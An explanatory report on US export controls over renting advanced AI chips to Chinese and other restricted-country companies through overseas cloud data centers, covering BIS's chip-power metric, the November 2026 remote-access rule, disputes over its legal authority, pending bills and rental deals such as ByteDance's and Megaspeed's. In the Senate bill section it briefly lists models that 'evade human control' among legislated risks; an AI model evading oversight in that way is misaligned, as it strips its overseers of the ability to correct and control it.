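# Restricting foreign access to AI computing through the cloud while keeping ordinary cloud services open

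## What foreign customers rent from the cloud, and why some of it worries governments

Cloud computing is the renting of storage, processors and software over a network. The provider keeps the machines in its data centers, and customers, who may be on another continent, pay for what they use. Most of the trade is routine, such as storing companies' files, running their websites and doing their accounts. A smaller part is renting the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. That part has become a national security matter in the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

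Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, under controls run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. A Chinese company that may not buy these chips can still look for a data center in another country that lawfully owns some, and rent time on them. Lawyers call this remote access, which generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips themselves, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On November 19, 2026, BIS published an interim final rule (one that takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments) to narrow that route. But the same foreign customers also use the cloud for a great deal that no government has much reason to stop.

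### What a provider sells, and who controls the machine

A hypothetical clothing retailer based in Shenzhen, China, sells to shoppers in Europe and keeps its product photographs in cloud storage. The retailer uploads the files, and the provider decides which disks hold them and keeps spare copies in case a disk fails. Storage can hold any data, including the data for an AI model, but disks do almost no calculating.

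The retailer's website needs ordinary processors, the general-purpose chips also found in every laptop. The provider uses software to divide one physical server into several "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer, and rents a few of them to the retailer. The retailer then chooses the operating system and the programs. It could run a small AI model on these processors, but a large one would be too slow to be useful.

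Then the retailer wants software that predicts which coat a shopper will click on, so it rents a server with eight AI chips for two weeks. As with the ordinary processors, the provider houses, powers, cools and repairs the server, while the retailer gets a login and installs whatever it wants. Renting out raw machinery like this is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Customers with larger projects rent thousands of AI chips, joined by a fast network so that the chips can work on one task.

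Last, the retailer pays for a chatbot that answers questions about returns. It sends text to an interface and gets text back. The provider chose the model, loaded it onto AI chips and decides which chip handles which question. The retailer may therefore use AI chips all day but cannot make them run anything else. Some providers also offer an intermediate service called fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads its own examples and the provider adjusts a model to fit them.

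In all these arrangements, the provider keeps the hardware and can cut the customer off. This is an advantage over selling chips, because a seller cannot easily recover a chip once it has been shipped abroad. The layers differ in how much control customers have over what the hardware computes. Storage customers have little to decide, and chatbot customers can only ask questions. Most of the worry is about rented AI chips, because they let a foreign customer use a very powerful machine and choose what it computes.

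A cloud "provider" may be several companies. The rules BIS wrote for overseas data centers in January 2025 allowed for one party to own the building, another to guard it, another to own the chips, another to handle network security and another to use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that customers may share the same machines, work may move between connected sites, and middlemen may hide who ends up with the computing power. A company that owns chips may therefore not know who is using them.

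### AI chips, training and inference

A chip is a piece of semiconductor, generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists AI, communications products, medical devices and weapons among the uses of more advanced chips. AI chips differ from other chips in how many simple calculations they can do at once. An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To use the model, a computer turns the input into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies numbers by weights and adds each product to a running total. Engineers call each of these steps a multiply-accumulate. Graphics processors are good at doing huge batches of them in parallel, and most of today's AI chips descend from graphics processors.

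Training produces the weights. The computer feeds an example through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this across a very large amount of data. For a large model, the chips must constantly exchange these corrections, so they need fast links to one another. Inference uses the finished model to answer questions, with the weights fixed. One server can often answer a question by itself, and separate questions can go to separate servers.

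A rule of thumb gives a sense of the difference in scale. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes roughly two per weight for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a thousand H100s would take about 74 days to complete this training run. In practice they would take a good deal longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Generating a 500-token answer with the finished model takes 2 × 70 billion × 500 operations, or 70 trillion, which one H100 at peak speed could do in less than a tenth of a second.

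Inference, like training, can need a lot of chips. About 50 million such answers an hour would keep the same thousand H100s busy at peak speed. In its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS described the infrastructure services that a data center must manage and limit as including both training and inference.

### Measuring a chip's power

To write rules about powerful chips, BIS needs a number for power. It uses total processing performance (TPP):

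TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to multiply, so the formula counts both speed and precision.

Nvidia's figure of 989.5 trillion operations per second already counts the multiplications and the additions separately. The H100 therefore does 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and its score is

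2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The official definition, as reprinted by the Mexican customs broker GOMSA (2026), has two rules that stop a manufacturer from choosing a flattering figure. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The speed must also be the one for "dense" calculations, in which the chip processes every number. Many chips run faster on "sparse" data, where they can skip zeros, and sellers often advertise that speed. The same text gives the example of a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which scores 4,800. That is also the threshold at which TPP alone brings a chip under the main US control on AI chips. The H100 scores more than three times as much.

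Newer chips score higher still. The legal news site National Law Review (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 and its B300 at about 54,000. For a group of chips, BIS calls the sum of their scores aggregate TPP, so the retailer's server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. The November 2026 rule sets its limit at an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, so an idle H100 has the same score as one that has been training a model for a month. It also leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference because the chip often has to wait for the model's weights to arrive. In its January 2026 rule, BIS therefore added a second limit alongside TPP, on how fast data can move between the chip and its memory.

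### Licenses, and which companies need them

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. BIS grants or refuses these licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers (in-country)", which are changes of user or use within one foreign country, so they can still apply to a chip long after its first sale. Each controlled item has a category number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

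An application's outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for it. Under a presumption of denial, officials reject the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while under case-by-case review they weigh the particulars without a default answer. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips bound for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided they scored below 21,000 TPP and stayed under the memory limit. Nvidia's H200, which scores the same as the H100, qualified easily. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, narrowly qualified, and the B200 did not. The applicant also had to show, among other things, that the total computing power of the chip model sent to China and Macau would be no more than half of what American customers had received, that an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips, and that the buyer would check who its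 own customers were. If the buyer planned to rent the chips out, BIS wanted a list of any remote users from China and seven other places.

For most of these controls, the relevant countries are those in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the list comes from the State Department's arms embargoes, and the State Department's version applies if the two differ. The list was not drawn up with AI in mind. Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs regime, is not in the group, so BIS names it separately each time.

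A company can count as Chinese even if it is located outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) has its headquarters there. If the Shenzhen retailer sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, and that subsidiary owns another in Ireland, all three are restricted-country companies. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023, and it applied wherever the chips were going.

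The combination can produce odd results. When BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, it did so only for chips going to users in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. An application to send H200s to the retailer in Shenzhen could get a case-by-case review, while an application to send the same chips to its Singapore subsidiary would face a presumption of denial. This makes some sense if overseas subsidiaries are the likelier way around the controls, but it shows how far the ownership test has drifted from the older idea of controlling where goods go. The test also doesn't depend on what a company does, so a clothes retailer and a maker of military drones in the same city get the same result.

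### Two aims and one machine

The government's aim has been fairly constant. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of drawing on civilian companies and research for military ends. It warned that advanced chips and supercomputers improve the ability to process and analyse data, and a later BIS press release described these chips as "critical for military advantage". For the cloud, the aim is to prevent companies and armed forces of restricted countries from gaining AI capability by renting hardware they are not allowed to buy.

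The other aim is to leave ordinary commerce alone. In its press release announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS said that the United States wanted "global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. BIS made no specific commitment there to companies such as Chinese retailers. But the rule's new license requirement does not cover small rentals or certain shopping and social-media software, so BIS evidently did not intend to stop all cloud business with such companies.

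The "super intelligence (SI) chips" in the same press release are AI chips. US documents from the autumn of 2026 use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" because President Trump ordered agencies to make the change on September 29, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law.

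The two aims are hard to pursue together because a rented AI chip has no fixed purpose. The retailer's eight-chip server does the same arithmetic whether the numbers represent coats, website clicks, the words of a language model or radar echoes. The customer can change its use in minutes by loading a different program, without altering the hardware. Many other goods with both civilian and military uses must at least be partly rebuilt or moved before they can switch from one use to the other. A server in a data center needs neither, and the person reprogramming it may be thousands of miles away.

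The provider's power to cut a customer off also gives limited protection, because a customer who has trained a model on the chips can download the file of weights and keep it after the rental ends. BIS addressed this problem in January 2026, when it required license applicants to verify that companies renting out the exported chips would not transfer weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agreed.

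## Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

For most of the cloud's history, BIS did not count renting a chip as exporting it. If the Shenzhen retailer rented eight AI chips in Singapore, the chips stayed in their building and the retailer received only the results of its calculations, so nobody had exported a chip to it. In November 2026, BIS found a way to regulate some rentals by attaching conditions to the shipments that brought the chips to the building. It is disputed whether Congress has given BIS the power to do all of this.

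### The old answer

In October 2008 a company wrote to BIS that firms had begun renting out computing power over the internet, and asked how the EAR applied. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts one company described. The EAR govern commodities, software and technology (technical know-how, such as plans and manuals). BIS reasoned that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider that also sent the customer controlled software would be exporting the software, but the rental would still not be an export.

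The letter also covered files that customers download. In BIS's view, if a company in Brazil rents a server in Texas, creates an export-controlled design on it and downloads the file, the provider has not exported the design, because the user gets the main benefit of sending it abroad. The user cannot be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. By the same reasoning, a provider that rents chips to a foreign AI developer does not export the model weights that the developer downloads.

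BIS told the company that because the service fell outside the EAR, providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality. But it said that section 744.6, a separate control on what US persons do, applied to cloud services too. Under that section, a US person needs a license for any service that the person knows will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS added that Treasury sanctions might require a separate license.

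Another company later asked about software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) explains that no software leaves the country, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. BIS applied this reasoning even to foreign governments using restricted encryption software.

The answer depends on whether the provider sends the customer an item. It was therefore the same for the retailer's product photographs, website, chatbot and eight AI chips, and would have been the same for ten thousand chips. The customer's nationality made no difference, and neither did its purpose, except for the weapons work covered by section 744.6. This was close to ideal for ordinary cloud business. Latham & Watkins, in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*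 (2026), credit the 2014 opinion with helping online software grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat each customer's session as a possible export.

An advisory opinion covers only the facts in the request, and BIS warned that other facts might lead to other obligations. The 2008 request described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on a shared pool of machines, through a provider that could not see what they were running. Today, a customer who rents a whole AI server can install any program on it, and the provider can identify the machine. BIS could have treated this as a different case, but its stated reason, that the provider ships nothing, applies equally to renting out an AI server. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies had based their compliance work on this understanding for nearly twenty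 years.

### Chips "for" a Chinese company

The October 2022 chip controls applied to shipments. According to Latham & Watkins, they generally did not stop companies in China from remotely using restricted chips located in the United States or elsewhere.

BIS revised the controls in a rule that took effect on November 17, 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the rule created the worldwide license requirement for restricted-country companies, which applies to advanced AI chips "for an entity" of that kind. BIS also wrote that it was concerned China could use rented infrastructure to undermine the controls, and it asked for public comments on how to respond, but it did not require a license for the rentals themselves.

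BIS made a far more ambitious attempt in the last week of the Biden administration, when it published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with easier or harder terms depending on the country's tier. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Because every shipment needed a license, BIS could have set terms for any overseas data center that wanted American chips, including terms about its customers.

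BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the agency announced that it would not, but it left the text in the regulations. The rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful class of chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, as part of the new worldwide requirement. Since BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the older one still applied.

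The official answer took a year. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS wrote that the 2023 requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, and that the policy of non-enforcement covered only chips that were not for restricted-country companies. But genuine data center operators that were otherwise complying with the EAR could keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice". Presumably some chips had reached Chinese-owned data centers outside China during the year of confusion, and BIS did not want to shut those down immediately. The guidance does not mention remote access or rentals.

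### What the November 2026 rule regulates

BIS announced the new rule on November 16, 2026, in a press release that describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say this about their own rules, and WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue this one.

BIS formally regulated the chip rather than the rental contract, but it made the rental a reason to require a license for the shipment. New section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip if the party doing so knows the chip is destined for a data center that gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million in aggregate TPP.

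Suppose an American manufacturer is about to sell servers with 2,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. If the manufacturer knows that the operator plans to rent half of the chips to a Chinese AI developer, it has to get a license before shipping. If the operator has no such plan, the manufacturer can ship without a license, but it has to tell the operator that switching to this kind of use later will require BIS's authorization.

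Now suppose that the operator signs the Chinese developer as a customer two years later. The chips stay in their racks and nobody in the United States is involved. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator must apply for a license. WilmerHale noted that this requirement covers anyone who has the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. It also noted that BIS made no exception for overseas data centers run by American companies.

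The rule can also cover chips that have never been in the United States. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an article by lawyers in National Law Review, explains that BIS kept its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which extends the EAR to certain foreign-made chips because they were produced with American technology. The article adds that a covered chip remains covered after somebody builds it into a foreign server.

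BIS will review applications case by case. Exporters cannot use the license exceptions that let them skip an application elsewhere in the EAR, unless BIS provides otherwise. Data centers that were already supplying this much computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, to continue. BIS also exempted certain systems that recommend products and content, and required licenses for chips going to five named countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America, regardless of their use.

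The same rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. That control therefore no longer applies when a Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips and downloads the weights, so BIS has to rely on stopping the training.

The rule leaves a large domestic gap because section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers abroad. Moving a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Virginia is none of these. Law firms describe the rule as a control on foreign facilities, and *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (Milbank, 2026) uses the phrase "non-U.S. data centers". So the Chinese developer that needs its Norwegian landlord to get a license could rent the same thousand H100s in Virginia, and section 744.24 would not apply. If the concern is what the developer does with the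 computing power, it is hard to see why Norway should be the more sensitive location. But the BIS press release gives a narrower aim, which is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing limits on shipments. On that view, renting out a chip that never left the United States does not get around those limits.

### The customer with more than half the computing power

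BIS also used the preamble to the new rule, the explanatory text that comes before the regulations, to reinterpret the 2023 control, though it presented this reading as what the control had always meant. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the passage, which says the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips on their way to a restricted-country company as the recipient. According to BIS, the words "for an entity" also covered exports on such a company's behalf, and it gave two examples. In one, the company buys the chips, directly or through somebody else. In the other, it is the only or main remote user of the data center's computing capacity, with more than 50 percent of the total.

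A rental can fail the 50 percent test but stay under the 12 million TPP limit in the new section 744.24, or the reverse. If a small data center with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, that company has 60 percent of the computing power, so on BIS's reading the exporter needed a license under the 2023 control. But 600 H100s come to about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the limit. If a data center with 10,000 H100s rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, the customer has only a tenth of the capacity, but its chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. The result of the 50 percent test can also change without the Chinese company doing anything. If the small data center's other customers leave, a company with 40 percent of the capacity may become the main user.

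The wording of the rules gives BIS's reading some support. The drafters wrote "for", although "to" would have been the obvious word if they had cared only about recipients. Two years before the argument about rentals arose, BIS also described its earlier controls as covering certain uses "on behalf of" companies from D:5 countries and Macau, in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, an October 2024 rule about trusted data centers.

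But neither text mentions remote users or a 50 percent test, and other evidence also counts against this reading. In the 2023 rule, BIS discussed rented infrastructure as a problem it had yet to solve, so it seems unlikely that BIS solved it in the same rule through its choice of preposition. The guidance of May 31, 2026, was meant to clarify this requirement and would have been a natural place to tell exporters about main remote users. BIS opened it by describing a license requirement for exports "to entities", and although it later used the word "for", it explained the requirement in terms of where a company and its parent have their headquarters. Lawyers writing after the new rule came out still described the earlier law in the old way. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls before November 2026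 did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places that could not receive the chips.

This matters to companies that shipped chips between 2023 and 2026. BIS told those "in violation of this requirement" to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. An exporter that sold servers to a Malaysian data center in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent most of them, may have thought it was following the 2009 opinion, but on BIS's reading it broke the law. The two positions are compatible, because the 2009 opinion was about the provider's service and the 2023 control is about the exporter's shipment, but BIS could have made the distinction much earlier.

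BIS reads "for" even more broadly in the new section. Holland & Knight report that it covers a customer from outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in the training, or provides models to such a company. BIS has an obvious reason to cover a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese client, but "provides models" is more troublesome. A European company that rents a large cluster and sells chatbot access to thousands of customers, including the Shenzhen retailer, might be "providing" a model to a restricted-country company, or might not, since the retailer gets answers but never receives the model. Under the 2014 reasoning, software that a customer uses without downloading has not been exported. If BIS now thinks otherwise about AI models, the rule might cover some very ordinary cloud services.

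### Whether BIS had the authority

WilmerHale raised the doubt two days after the announcement. The firm wrote that BIS appeared to be claiming power over a service that non-US companies provide outside the United States, and that it was unclear whether the statute supported every part of the rule. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, together with certain activities of US persons.
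2. Renting out a chip's computing power is not an export, a reexport or a transfer, and it is not one of those activities.
3. In section 744.24, BIS requires a license for renting out computing power.
4. So BIS has gone beyond the statute.

The description of the statute seems right, since BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including US Persons Activities Controls* describes the power over US persons as concerning weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them, and foreign military intelligence services. That power is little help with a Norwegian operator, which is not a US person, or with a Chinese customer training a language model for sale.

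BIS could decide that the statute covers renting, since an advisory opinion is only a letter and an agency can change its position. But if using a chip over a network counted as exporting it, so would using the server behind the retailer's website, and BIS would have to decide which of the world's cloud services to exempt. It has not done this. Lawyers in Legal 500 concluded that the new rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

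BIS's best reply is that section 744.24 requires a license for sending or transferring a chip, not for renting one out, and that export licensing has long depended partly on what will happen to goods after they arrive. The 2009 letter itself provides a precedent. An exception called APP then let exporters ship certain computers without a license, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, physically or over a network. BIS held that this condition still applied when the buyer used the computer for a cloud service, even though the service was outside the EAR. The condition stopped applying only where the provider pooled so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. The customer checks that BIS required in January 2026 for chips going to China worked in a similar way, since they were meant to prevent unauthorized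 remote access (Federal Register 2026).

This reply works well for chips that have not shipped yet. If BIS can block a chip's export to Norway, it can presumably do so because of who will use the chip there.

For chips already in Norway, BIS has to argue that a new use is a "transfer (in-country)". The term does include changes of use, so the argument has some support in the text, but it is still strained. A data center that rents capacity to one customer on Monday and another on Tuesday is, in the ordinary sense, put to the same use both days, which is renting out capacity. To call this a change of use, BIS has to treat the customer's identity as part of the use.

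The 90-day requirement for existing providers is the weakest part. Suppose the operator in Norway has rented the same thousand chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 and continues to do so. It ships nothing and the chips' use doesn't change, so it is difficult to say what BIS would be licensing except the rental. WilmerHale also wrote that BIS did not identify which prohibition in the EAR such a license would lift. BIS might argue that operators with a single dominant Chinese customer had been covered since 2023, but that wouldn't account for the others.

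Critics can also point to statements made before the rule came out. WilmerHale noted that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed that power. Senator Dave McCormick, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign actors train AI models on American chips they reach remotely. A release from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) gave the example of a Chinese company renting a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center, the same case BIS now says it can handle without a new law.

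This is embarrassing for BIS, but I don't think it would be decisive in court, because a senator's view of existing law doesn't bind anyone and the bill would do things that section 744.24 cannot.

### What Congress would add

The House of Representatives first passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, and on January 12, 2026, the House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Latham & Watkins. The bill would let BIS license remote access in addition to exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

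The US House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as "access on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" to an item under US export jurisdiction. The access must be "by a foreign person through a network connection", which includes the internet and cloud services, and from somewhere "other than where the item is physically located". The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

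Almost nothing in this definition is specific to AI or China. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands items under US jurisdiction to mean everything subject to the EAR, which includes, with specific exclusions, everything in the United States and American products anywhere in the world. A foreign person could be a Canadian university. The retailer's website, running on ordinary processors in Virginia, would fit every part of the definition except the Secretary's finding of risk. BIS alone would therefore have to separate dangerous rentals from ordinary cloud services, by writing regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a license. The bill requires the Secretary to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including their effect on the US economy, but BIS would not need the committees' approval.

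Senators McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a more careful version, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods it specifically controls, and only infrastructure as a service, so it would not cover using somebody else's chatbot. The Secretary would have to find that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk", which is harder than showing that it could pose one. The senators' examples include training models that make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, that carry out automated cyberattacks, or that evade human control. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so BIS could add others. The power would expire after ten years.

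The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a separate House bill, is mostly about shipments. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, described it as an attempt at congressional oversight after the Trump administration upended a bipartisan consensus on keeping advanced chips from China. As introduced, the bill would require a license to export chips to companies from six countries and give Congress 30 days to block each license. Remote access comes up in only two places. The government would have to write a strategy covering "physical and remote access" by those countries, and American companies seeking "trusted" status would have to meet security standards that include remote access.

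The bill would let a trusted company send chips to its own data centers in most countries without the licenses that sections 742.6 and 744.23 require. The exemption does not mention section 744.24, which did not exist when the sponsors wrote the bill. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a trusted American company could ship its chips to Norway without those licenses but would still need a license to rent enough of them to a Chinese customer.

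| | November 2026 rule | House remote access bill | Senate remote access bill | AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What could need a license | Sending or transferring chips to certain data centers | Remote access itself | Remote access through infrastructure as a service | Sending or transferring chips |
| Items | Advanced AI chips, and related hardware, software and technology | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List | AI chips for data centers, and products containing them |
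| Customers | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Companies from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela |
| Rentals of chips inside the United States | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if the user is abroad | Not covered |

Both remote access bills would close the gap over data centers in Virginia and end most of the argument about statutory authority. Neither had become law when WilmerHale wrote on November 18, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act on January 21, 2026 (Select Committee on China, *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology*, 2026). Congress could also use the annual defense bill, to which it often attaches other measures. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends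 on January 3, 2027, will lapse and must be reintroduced.

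## How restricted companies have used rented chips, and the case for stopping them

The usual case for restricting chip rentals to Chinese developers is that AI progress depends on computing power, that renting chips gives a developer most of what it would get by buying them, and that what it builds can then reach the Chinese armed forces. If all this is true, it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip and allow its rental. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) puts this inconsistency at the core of the case for cloud controls. There is good evidence that Chinese developers rent chips instead of buying them, and reasonable evidence that losing the rentals would slow them down. The evidence that their work reaches the armed forces is mostly indirect.

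### Who has been renting

One of the best-documented large deals involves ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, part of its Blackwell generation, in Malaysia for research and development. Aolani Cloud, a young company, would own and run the hardware, which was worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. It had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and Tom's Hardware thought it very likely that serving ByteDance was its main business. The arrangement was lawful, and Nvidia did not object to it.

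Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cluster's aggregate TPP would be roughly 1.3 billion, or 108 times the limit in the November 2026 rule. At peak speed, the cluster would take less than a day to complete the training run that would take a thousand H100s 74 days. However, ByteDance may not get the whole cluster. After BIS announced the rule, bankers began to reassess their plans to finance Aolani's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

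Tan reports that Tencent, another Chinese technology giant, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 to use 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Tencent also reportedly had a five-year lease on 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle. Oracle cancelled that lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. The cancellation came before BIS published the rule, so informal pressure can evidently work on an American provider.

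Smaller companies also rent chips. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan thinks that many chips are enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tan may be right about the largest models, but 2,300 B200s running at peak speed could complete the 74-day training run in about two weeks.

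In another case, from 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet might have taken months, so each engineer packed a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model in Malaysia and fly home with it, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

The evidence about public bodies is thinner. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. But some may not have obtained it, and some may be universities rather than weapons institutes. An older report, relayed in TweakTown's *Loophole*, cites anonymous sources who said that ByteDance had rented Nvidia chips from Oracle for use in the United States and that state-owned China Telecom had made similar arrangements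 with other providers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, the company that did most to put overseas data centers in the news, may have done something quite different from renting. It is based in Singapore and began as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company. ChinaTalk puts the purchases at $7.5 billion or more.

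US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), citing a joint government statement, reported that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of chips to go to China itself. The Justice Department is running a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

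The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026. The New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to an affair with her and resigned. Beijing rejects the spying allegation, and no court has ruled on it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23. The same day, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that need a license to receive goods under US export controls. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the stated reason as a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department therefore didn't have to establish that any of them had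 already diverted chips.

One of the seven was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's unit in Singapore. In 2024 Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, which pledged its whole business as security, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that BIS was wrong to list it. Even if Alibaba is right, a customer whose subsidiary lends to its cloud provider, and can claim the provider's assets if the provider defaults, is closer to being an owner than an ordinary cloud customer is.

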